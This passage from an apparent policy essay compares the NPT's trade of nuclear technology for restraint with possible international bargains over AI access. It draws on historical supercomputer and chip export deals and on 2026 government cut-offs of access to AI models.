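Stafford and Trager, who test their model on the history of the NPT, recount that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states that had none. The superpowers had not originally planned to share technology. Many of the states without nuclear weapons objected that the ban would permanently divide the world into five states that could have them and a majority that could not. Some had a real alternative to signing, since American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objecting countries could build nuclear weapons within a decade. Stafford and Trager quote the historian Hilborne, who writes that these countries "realized that signing the treaty could have economic and security drawbacks" and insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful technology.

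The superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967. Article IV of their August 1967 draft included only a right to take part in exchanging information. The final text, approved by the UN General Assembly in June 1968, extended the exchange to equipment and materials and added a duty to facilitate it. Article VI, another concession, committed all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. *Into the bargain*, a doctoral thesis on the years 1958 to 1970, attributes the success of the nuclear "have-nots" partly to the need for broad international consent and partly to simultaneous talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. It adds that the Vietnam War made the United States less willing to give them the nuclear security assurances they also wanted.

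Historians disagree about whether states accepted restraint in exchange for access to technology. Stafford and Trager argue that the promise of access was essential to persuading states to give up the option of nuclear weapons, whatever the Americans privately intended. They also see their Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. In their account, the superpowers conceded access because several states were close to a bomb, and most of the others were far enough away to value help with nuclear energy more than the option of building one.

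Swango (2014) rejects the idea that the treaty traded nuclear assistance for a promise not to acquire weapons. In Stafford and Trager's summary, the United States did not commit to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Swango agrees that the non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies demanded something in return for joining. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the suppliers accepted that demand as a condition of the deal or wrote down in general terms what they were doing anyway.

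For a bargain over AI, it matters whether treaty members got anything that outsiders did not. At first, Article IV gave members little exclusive benefit, even if they wanted a reactor. Article III allowed suppliers to sell nuclear goods to non-members without nuclear weapons as long as international inspectors monitored those goods. The buyer did not have to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection. India never joined, yet its power station at Tarapur ran on American fuel during the 1970s.

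The exclusive benefit came later, after suppliers became more cautious. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor called CIRUS. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1955, and the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The main exporters responded to the explosion by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports. From 1992 those rules required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, as the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. By adding conditions, suppliers narrowed the exchange and gave states a stronger reason to join the treaty.

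### A 25-year trial

The restraint was not permanent at first, because Article X required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty came into force and decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. This provision was a compromise between the superpowers, who wanted no end date, and the European allies whose objections Onderco describes.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why such a compromise can suit both sides. In the model, states expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. Signing permanently could leave one of them stuck with a bad share, and refusing to sign would lose the gains. They can instead sign for a limited period, see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. This trial period is worth more when the division is more uncertain, and less when outside events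 affect the results so much that nobody can tell what the agreement itself has done. Koremenos uses the NPT as the main case, and argues that its members faced this kind of uncertainty and adopted the solution the model predicts.

Governments in 1970 could not reliably predict what Article IV would be worth to them. In the early 1970s the IAEA expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the world had only about 350 that year. A government that signed in 1970 hoping for a nuclear-powered economy therefore overestimated the article's value. A government that feared inspections would ruin its nuclear industry was also wrong, since West Germany and Japan both built large industries under the treaty. By 1995 members knew how these hopes and fears had turned out, which made a permanent commitment easier to judge.

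At the extension conference of April and May 1995, a group led by Indonesia proposed rolling periods of 25 years, which would have kept a recurring date for renegotiation. Canada proposed an indefinite extension and gathered more than 100 sponsors, a clear majority. The members then decided without a vote that the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely". Alongside the extension, they adopted a decision to strengthen the review process, another setting out principles on disarmament, inspections and peaceful uses, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

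States without nuclear weapons gave up some bargaining power when they agreed in 1995 to make the treaty permanent. Until then, the five nuclear powers had to consider that the treaty might lapse or continue only for a short time. Afterwards they faced review conferences every five years, whose failure would not end anyone's obligations. Many members insisted that the permanent treaty did not give the five a permanent right to their weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft at the 2026 conference included that principle and the fourth revision left it out. The extension alone does not explain slow disarmament, since the American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after 1995. But Spaniel's argument that a state may lose its concessions once it can no longer threaten to build weapons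 applies here too. Laggards in AI that agree to make a trial period permanent should expect to have less influence afterwards.

The treaty is permanent, but any member can withdraw from it. A withdrawing state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe the "extraordinary events" that have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state itself decides whether such events have occurred. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. Other members never agreed on whether this was valid, and UN documents still count 191 parties, including North Korea.

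Article X also does not cover what happens to the technology a departing state has received. Suppliers fill this gap in their own contracts. American law, for instance, requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States a right to demand its goods back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends international inspections. A supplier would struggle to take back a reactor that had been running for twenty years, but it can stop sending fuel and parts. The supplier of an AI model has no such leverage over a state that already has the weights.

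### Whether assistance bought restraint

The best evidence that assistance worked concerns states' decisions to join nonproliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2020) argues that after 1974 most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the book's case studies of governments' decisions show that the offer of technology was effective in persuading states to join these agreements, above all the NPT. Joining then made it harder for a state to choose nuclear weapons later.

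Stafford and Trager think assistance mattered for some countries, including Egypt. Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, the year it concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It never received the American power reactors. Egypt shelved its plans after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and construction of its first nuclear power station began only in 2022, with a Russian supplier. It has remained in the treaty throughout. The offer of assistance may well explain why Egypt ratified, but it cannot explain four decades of restraint without the reactors.

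Nuclear assistance can also explain only part of the treaty's membership. More than 80 states had joined by the first review conference in 1975, before most suppliers had tightened their export conditions. Of the 186 members without the right to nuclear weapons, only about two dozen run nuclear power stations today. Many more benefit from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and provides equipment for uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its main fund is around €90 million a year, an average of about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries that share it. The programme also supports projects in Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Most members probably had no wish for nuclear weapons, so a small benefit, or none, was enough to keep them in the treaty.

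In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Civilian projects make a weapon easier to build by training scientists and supplying materials. India's CIRUS reactor fits this pattern. Fuhrmann also examines South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons before dismantling them.

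Two other studies looked at narrower kinds of help. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or plants that can produce it. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied IAEA technical cooperation projects since 1972, a multilateral programme that earlier work had ignored. It found that projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

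These correlations could also arise because governments already considering a bomb ask for the most useful help. Controlling for threats and wealth reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot observe governments' private intentions. Proliferation could remain rare even if assistance makes it more likely. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have. A treaty that made assistance conditional might have raised a few states' chances of building a bomb while keeping many others from trying.

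Fuhrmann's own results point that way, since NPT membership reduced the chance that a state would start a weapons programme. This comparison has the opposite bias, because states with no interest in a bomb find it easiest to join. In a later study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each government was to make such commitments in general. They still found that the treaty had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Their result covers membership as a whole, including inspections and political pressure, so it doesn't show how much Article IV contributed.

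The most useful finding for a bargain over AI comes from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017). Miller accepts that a civilian energy programme makes a state technically more able to build a bomb, but finds that such programmes have seldom led to one. One reason is that foreign suppliers and inspectors are more likely to notice a secret weapons project in a country where they already work. The other is that a state that depends on imported reactors and fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

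In the mid-1970s, South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's second power reactor and broader relations between the two countries. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. The United States also had troops in the country, so it is impossible to say how much the threat to the reactor's financing influenced the decision. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, concludes from such cases that Washington may have to take risks itself to convince a partner that the whole relationship is at stake.

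The two sets of findings have different implications for an AI agreement, depending on the kind of help it offers. Training engineers and handing over weights are closest to the sensitive assistance that Kroenig studied. Supplying models or computing capacity as a service is closer to the reactor imports that Miller studied, as long as the service is hard to replace.

### Reactors, fuel and rival suppliers

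Nuclear technology can create this kind of dependence. A power reactor runs for 40 to 60 years and needs fresh fuel every year or two, along with spare parts and specialist maintenance. Most operators buy fuel made for their reactor design. If suppliers cut a country off in the tenth year, it could lose decades of electricity from a plant it has already paid for.

Suppose an inducement is worth 1.5 times the yearly cost of restraint in its first year. If it loses 2% of its value annually, a plausible rate for an ageing power station, the staying condition implies that a state free to leave would stay for 21 years. If it keeps only a quarter of its value each year, like the AI package in the earlier example, the state would stay for one year.

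But a durable benefit gives the supplier leverage only if the country cannot get it elsewhere. Suppose a reactor brings a country a benefit of 1 a year and has 30 years left to run. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanently losing its fuel would deprive the country of 9.6 in present value. If another supplier could step in after two years, the loss would be only 1.9, and the first supplier would have about four-fifths less leverage even though the reactor is just as useful.

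Something like this happened to the United States, which in the 1960s supplied almost all the enriched uranium used in non-communist countries' power reactors. During the 1970s the Soviet Union began selling enrichment services to Western Europe, and European governments built their own plants through two consortia, Urenco and Eurodif. After a 1978 law obliged the United States to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, it stopped fuelling India's Tarapur plant. France took over in 1982, and China and Russia later supplied fuel as well. The cut-off angered India but did not bring it into the NPT.

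In 2005 the United States decided to end India's isolation. Until then, according to Levine (2015), *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had both ruled out peaceful nuclear trade with India because it had refused to join the treaty. The group granted India an exemption in 2008. India thus obtained most of what Article IV offers while keeping its weapons, which weakened the argument that only treaty members could expect such trade.

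Competition among suppliers has also changed what members must give up. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed what American officials call the "gold standard" agreement. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* reports that it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two routes to bomb material, and accepted stricter inspections under the IAEA's additional protocol. The Daily Signal's *US Reaches Nuclear Power Deal With Saudi Arabia* reports that when Saudi Arabia negotiated its own agreement, it had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead.

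The two governments signed the Saudi agreement on 22 July 2026. It is to last 30 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump approves landmark US–Saudi deal on peaceful use of nuclear energy*, and does not include the gold standard. Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that under the text the United States will support a Saudi decision to develop enrichment and will not require the additional protocol. Al-Monitor's *US, Saudi Arabia sign landmark nuclear power agreement* (2026) adds that enrichment would follow a two-year joint study, and that Congress has 90 days to review the deal and can try to block it. President Trump denied that the deal allows enrichment, and *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (Dalton, 2026) gives both accounts. The outcome matters to the Emirates because their agreement entitles them to terms no less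 favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. A concession to one laggard can therefore lead another to demand more in return for its restraint.

Saudi Arabia could use rival offers to escape the extra conditions, but not the basic requirement to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are supposed to sell reactors only to states that accept such inspection. China has continued to supply Pakistan, arguing that its commitments there predate its membership, but such exceptions are few. The suppliers have competed on price, financing and enrichment while keeping the inspection requirement.

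The companies that release open-weight models have no such minimum. A ministry that downloads one does not have to accept inspections or renounce anything, and no supplier can later withhold the model as it could reactor fuel. If a state lost API access to a leading company's models, it would have to wait a few months for an equally good free model. Computing capacity is closer to reactor fuel, but its supplier would need competitors to agree on common conditions, as the nuclear exporters did after 1974.

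Export rules can help suppliers bargain, but the countries that need the technology see them differently. At a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, one group of states called limits on peaceful nuclear exports to developing countries inconsistent with the treaty, according to the United Nations record. The suppliers reply that the exchange was always conditional. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that a state has a right to the benefits only if it meets its nonproliferation obligations, and that Article I forbids the nuclear powers to help others towards a bomb "in any way".

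Both sides can cite the decisions of 1995, when the members agreed that new supply arrangements should require full inspections and that states meeting this condition should get preferential treatment. The rules have tightened since, particularly for enrichment. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology that an NPT member in good standing could still fail to meet. The treaty's words "fullest possible" have not changed since 1968, but the suppliers have decided what counts as possible. Later rules of this kind are a particular risk for a laggard that accepts an open-ended promise.

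### The dispute after the 2026 Review Conference

The eleventh Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that delegations expressed general support for all three of the treaty's pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses, so peaceful uses did not cause the failure. The main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

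The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not submit the draft for adoption. He then sought agreement on a smaller step, a procedural decision on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the last day, Elbahtimy (2026) writes that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had also become indifferent to the draft after the president removed or weakened passages that the nuclear powers disliked.

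The quarrel over one sentence stems from a disagreement about Article IV. Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* explains that Iran regards its nuclear programme, including enrichment, as a sovereign right under that article. The United States has long denied that the treaty gives anyone a specific right to enrich. The text settles little, since it protects the "production" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without mentioning enrichment, and makes the right depend on compliance with a ban on acquiring weapons. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons, according to IAEA figures reported by DW. At the conference the American delegate said that enrichment to such levels had no civilian purpose.

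In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were to last until 2030, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began expanding its programme the next year. American and Israeli forces struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, warned before the conference that the attacks had serious implications for the treaty, including for inspections.

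Some Iranian politicians concluded that membership was no longer worthwhile. One member of parliament wrote in a post that the NPT had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from attack by nuclear powers, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). A few weeks before the conference opened, another introduced a bill to leave the treaty, according to Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). The first complaint is about the staying condition, although Western governments would answer that Iran lost its benefits by violating its inspection agreement. One analyst told DW that the threats were more useful to Tehran as diplomatic leverage than as policy, because leaving could bring more pressure and further attacks. In October Iran's envoy was still claiming rights under the treaty, and told the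 UN General Assembly that no state could rewrite it to undermine Iran's access to nuclear energy, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran's right to nuclear energy*, 2026).

Doubts about disarmament may harm the bargain more than the promise of peaceful technology does. According to BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026), states permanently renounced nuclear weapons in return for the right to peaceful technology and the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. It argues that the disarmament promise has become much harder to believe since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Giving every member all the reactors it wanted would not resolve that complaint.

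In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The members will hold their next Review Conference in 2031. Because they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, it will remain in force whether or not they agree by then on what Article IV entitles them to.

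## What happened when computing power and AI access were offered for restraint

Governments have also bargained over computing power and, more recently, access to AI models, with the United States nearly always the supplier. These deals were much smaller than the NPT, and in several of them the supplier wanted trade or political loyalty rather than nonproliferation. But they are the closest anyone has come to trying an AI inducement.

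### A weather computer for India

In the 1980s a few American and Japanese companies made the world's fastest computers. The US government controlled exports of these machines because they could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986) explains that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower machines took more than 150 hours.

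The two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. American negotiators wanted their own people to operate the machine and inspect it without warning. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the Americans reportedly dropped both demands. India also refused an outdated model. N. Seshagiri, who ran the government's computer development, said India would not retrieve from the rubbish what others were throwing away. India had some leverage because Japan also made supercomputers, although Washington and Tokyo had agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale.

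India and the United States signed an agreement in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, and settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a minister's written answer to the upper house of India's parliament that November, confirms that the Americans would not release the larger model. The minister defended the smaller one by saying that its processor was identical to those in the larger one. He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports would keep up with the technology and with India's growing ability to use it, which on paper gave India a form of renewed access.

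In exchange for the Cray supercomputer, India accepted limits on who could use it and for what, but did not renounce nuclear weapons, missiles or the right to build its own computers. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the machine stayed under direct American security at a weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States barred nuclear and space research on it. The limits seem to have worked, since the Indian press complained in 1992 that engineers developing a combat aircraft and missiles could not get time on the machine.

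The next sale went much worse. Auerbach's 1993 newspaper report, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes a $10 million supercomputer that Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. After two years, the administration of the first President Bush was still arguing about how to stop anyone using it for nuclear weapons or missiles, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then its technology was 11 years old and no other customer wanted it, so Cray used the machine to test spare parts.

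India already had a substitute. C-DAC, a state computing centre founded in 1988, linked up to 256 small, easily available computers to work on parts of a problem at the same time. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that C-DAC produced its first machine, Param, within three years for 370 million rupees, somewhat more than the price of one advanced Cray. By 1993 the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far behind Cray's best. This Param cost about $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany had bought one.

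A Cray official blamed Washington for creating a competitor, and Auerbach likewise presents Param as India's response to its licensing battles. The dates support only part of this account. C-DAC began work in 1988, the year India signed the contract for its first Cray and about two years before the company built the second, so the cancelled sale of that machine cannot have caused the Param project. The refusal of the XMP-24 and the conditions on the XMP-14 are more likely causes, and India may have wanted a computer industry anyway.

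The makers of the Indian machines and the sellers of Crays disagreed about how well the Indian machines could replace Crays. India's National Aerospace Laboratory said its Flosolver matched the weather centre's Cray for a fortieth of the price, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped to move the forecasting programs to Param before taking a job with Cray's parent company, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the programs had been written for a Cray. The strongest evidence that the Indian machines fell short came from India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers but was planning in 1996 to buy a Cray because its own machines needed modifying for some fast jobs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also concluded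 in 1998 that Indian, Russian and Chinese supercomputers had limited capabilities.

American policy had changed by then. IBM installed a supercomputer at the Bangalore institute in 1994, two years after India abandoned the Cray, and had made it four times faster by mid-1997 (Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*). One former C-DAC scientist thought the renewed supply was a trap. He feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own development once they had Crays, and that the United States would then refuse them the latest models again. In Spaniel's model, a state that expects to lose its ability to build weapons has the same worry. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which the computer agreements had never prohibited.

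### Russia and the test ban

Russia signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. A country that cannot explode a warhead has to check in other ways that its ageing weapons still work, mainly by simulating explosions on fast computers. Supercomputers would therefore have been an unusually fitting inducement, since simulations replace some of the testing that the treaty bans.

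Russian officials said the United States had offered computer technology in return for Russia's signature, but their accounts differed. In Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*, they said American negotiators had hinted in 1995 that Russian scientists would get access to the technology. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales* (December 1996), they said the United States had pledged two supercomputers. State Department spokesman James Rubin denied that anyone had made a statement that could fairly be taken as a commitment. He said the United States had offered scientific exchange only on unclassified subjects (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase*, 1997).

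The surviving official records mostly support Rubin. *Russia's Request for the Export of U.S. Computers for Stockpile Maintenance* (Johnson, 1996), a GAO statement given to Congress six days after the signing, confirms that the two governments discussed working together on the safety and security of their stockpiles while they negotiated the treaty. American officials required that the projects be unclassified and that they not improve Russian weapons or help design new ones. Any access to computers would have to follow export law, and an official at an American laboratory said the projects under discussion did not require computer exports. These are American records, so they cannot rule out an informal hint.

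Lindemuth (2009), in *U.S.–Russian Nuclear Cooperation and the CTBT*, writes that joint research between the two countries' weapons laboratories became the major element of a process to ensure Russia's compliance with the treaty. The leaders of the Russian laboratories strongly favoured the collaboration. The knowledge and contacts from such work lose value slowly, and either side could stop supplying them.

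The United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From October 1995 exporters needed a licence to sell Russia anything above 7,000 MTOPS, or above 2,000 if the buyer was military or worked on weapons. Two American companies applied for licences to supply Russian weapons laboratories, reportedly for modelling pollution. In the summer of 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, asked for a far more powerful machine, a Convex rated at 22,000 to 35,000 MTOPS. GAO thought it unlikely that any Russian weapons laboratory had a computer above about 3,500. Mikhailov said openly that the Convex would help maintain the nuclear stockpile.

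In October the government returned the companies' applications without action, which blocked the sales. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency had all voted against the Convex application, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The Wisconsin Project had campaigned against the sales.

The laboratories had other suppliers. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, reports that Silicon Graphics sent four machines worth $650,000 to the laboratory at Chelyabinsk in September 1996. The buyer had said they were for modelling water pollution, and the company did not seek a licence. That month an IBM subsidiary sold 16 computers through two Russian companies, and one more in November, for a total of $2.1 million (Arms Control Today, 1998).

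Most of these sales took place in the month Russia signed the treaty, before the United States refused the licences. Russia was therefore already buying on the market while its official requests were pending, not in response to a broken American promise. Mikhailov announced the purchases in January 1997 and said the new machines were ten times as powerful as any Russia had owned. According to *Sales of High Performance Computers to Russia’s Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (Johnson, 1997), linking the machines together could have given one laboratory about 14,000 MTOPS, seven times the American limit for military buyers.

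IBM pleaded guilty in July 1998 and agreed to pay $8.67 million. The next year Russia moved the 16 IBM computers to a civilian centre. By then, less than three years after the illegal export, their speed of about 10,000 MTOPS was no longer remarkable. In July 1999 President Clinton announced that civilian buyers in Russia would be able to buy machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, and that the limit for military buyers would rise to 6,500. Similarly, the American limit for supercomputers was 260 MTOPS in early 1994, and by 1997 a good desktop computer ran at about 300.

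Russia kept to the test ban without getting the computers it had asked for. President Yeltsin sent the treaty to parliament for ratification in November 1999, a month after the US Senate had rejected it (Arms Control Today's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT*). Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew the ratification in 2023. Mikhailov had said in 1997 that Russia would obey the ban and use simulations to design new warheads, so the computers it did buy also made the ban easier to keep.

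The United States still lost some trust over the dispute. After the refusal, a Russian official named Petrov told a newspaper that "the Indians said we would be cheated" (Outlook India's *Access Denied*). India had declined to sign the test ban. Whether or not the Americans had promised anything, Russia was now presenting the suspicions of India, another laggard, as its own experience.

### Chips for China and the Gulf

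AI chips are the modern equivalent of Cray supercomputers. In 2025 and 2026, the United States decided to sell older or weaker chips to China for the sake of trade and market share. It did not ask China to stop developing any kind of AI in return, though the sales are sometimes described as a bargain.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just within earlier export limits. It had about a seventh of the peak computing speed of Nvidia's H100 but a little more memory, which made it good at running existing models. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Officials linked the change to negotiations in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United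 States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

China responded by discouraging its companies from buying the chips. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden controls in them. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop ordering another reduced-performance chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Huawei and other Chinese companies already made AI chips, but these were slower and in short supply. Beijing was willing to accept worse computing for a time so that domestic manufacturers would have customers.

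In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has more than six times the peak speed of the H20, though Nvidia already had a newer generation on the market. The rules published in January 2026 capped China's purchases at half the number sold to American customers, required testing in the United States and excluded military uses. Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away. Beijing then reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies, so it was limiting its own imports.

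China's response is weak evidence that it would reject any inducement. The offer was a fixed package one generation out of date, from a supplier that had cut off the previous chip without warning in April and whose commerce secretary had described dependence as the goal. A government could refuse those terms and still value assured supplies of current chips. The episode shows that a laggard with its own industry may treat an offer of outdated technology as a threat to that industry. Seshagiri had reacted to old supercomputers in much the same way.

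The United States asked for more from the Gulf states, which had money and electricity but no chip industry. After Washington extended its licensing rules to the region in October 2023, the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a preliminary understanding that could allow the country to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirates promised to prevent chips from reaching others and to invest in American data centres at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to receive chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

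These conditions resemble safeguards, since a recipient had to account for the chips, protect them and keep its distance from Chinese suppliers. But they required alignment with the United States and protection against diversion to China, and left recipients free to train whatever they liked. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released an open reasoning model called K2 Think in September 2025. A laggard that has accepted inspection of its chips has accepted part of what a limit on training would need, but the Gulf agreements do not show what it would demand in return for accepting the limit itself.

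### Two cut-offs in 2026

Access to models became a diplomatic issue in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai, the White House blocked the company's plan to extend access to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Germany's central bank called for European access. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank, and a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country should not assume it would always get new models early.

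These governments all wanted to find the flaws in their banks' software before an attacker did. This matters for designing an inducement, because demand for a model was greatest where it was dangerous for someone else to have it. Anthropic later extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, and they used Mythos to check systems in sectors such as health care, power and water.

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not an American citizen, including foreigners living in the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order followed a disagreement about a way of bypassing the models' safeguards and came when Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners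 from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days later. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" at the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The plan would have helped members of the group build better cyber defences against rivals such as China. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Americans asked anyone for restraint in return, so this too was a proposal about alliance. The summit produced nine declarations but no agreement on access.

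Washington reversed the directive within weeks. No open model caught up with Fable 5 in that time, so few foreign users can have found an equal replacement. The practical loss was small, but the directive showed every foreign government that its access depended on a letter from the commerce secretary. RUSI expected the directive to strengthen the case for national AI systems and open-weight models. It cited the European Commission's package on technological sovereignty and a British group, including the arms company BAE Systems, that planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both must have been in preparation before 12 June, so the directive can only have added to their support.

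A second cut-off affected Britain in the autumn, when the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with the AI Security Institute, which had been testing them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had changed its mind. The institute wanted this access to look for dangers, and nothing else can replace it, because testing a free model released months later would not reveal a closed model's dangers before its launch. Early testing is therefore an inducement that would not waste, since each new model makes it valuable again.

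Both decisions hurt friendly governments that had broken no agreement. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader stops delivering because a laggard has fallen too far behind to be worth compensating. In these two cases, the reasons were a security flaw and a change of policy towards a foreign regulator. A laggard assessing the risk that a leader will stop delivering would have to follow American domestic politics as well as the gap in capability.

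### The Chinese offer

On 17 June, during the G7 summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global organisation for AI cooperation that Beijing was setting up. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasts China's cheap or free models with the American plan for trusted partners. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation in Shanghai in July.

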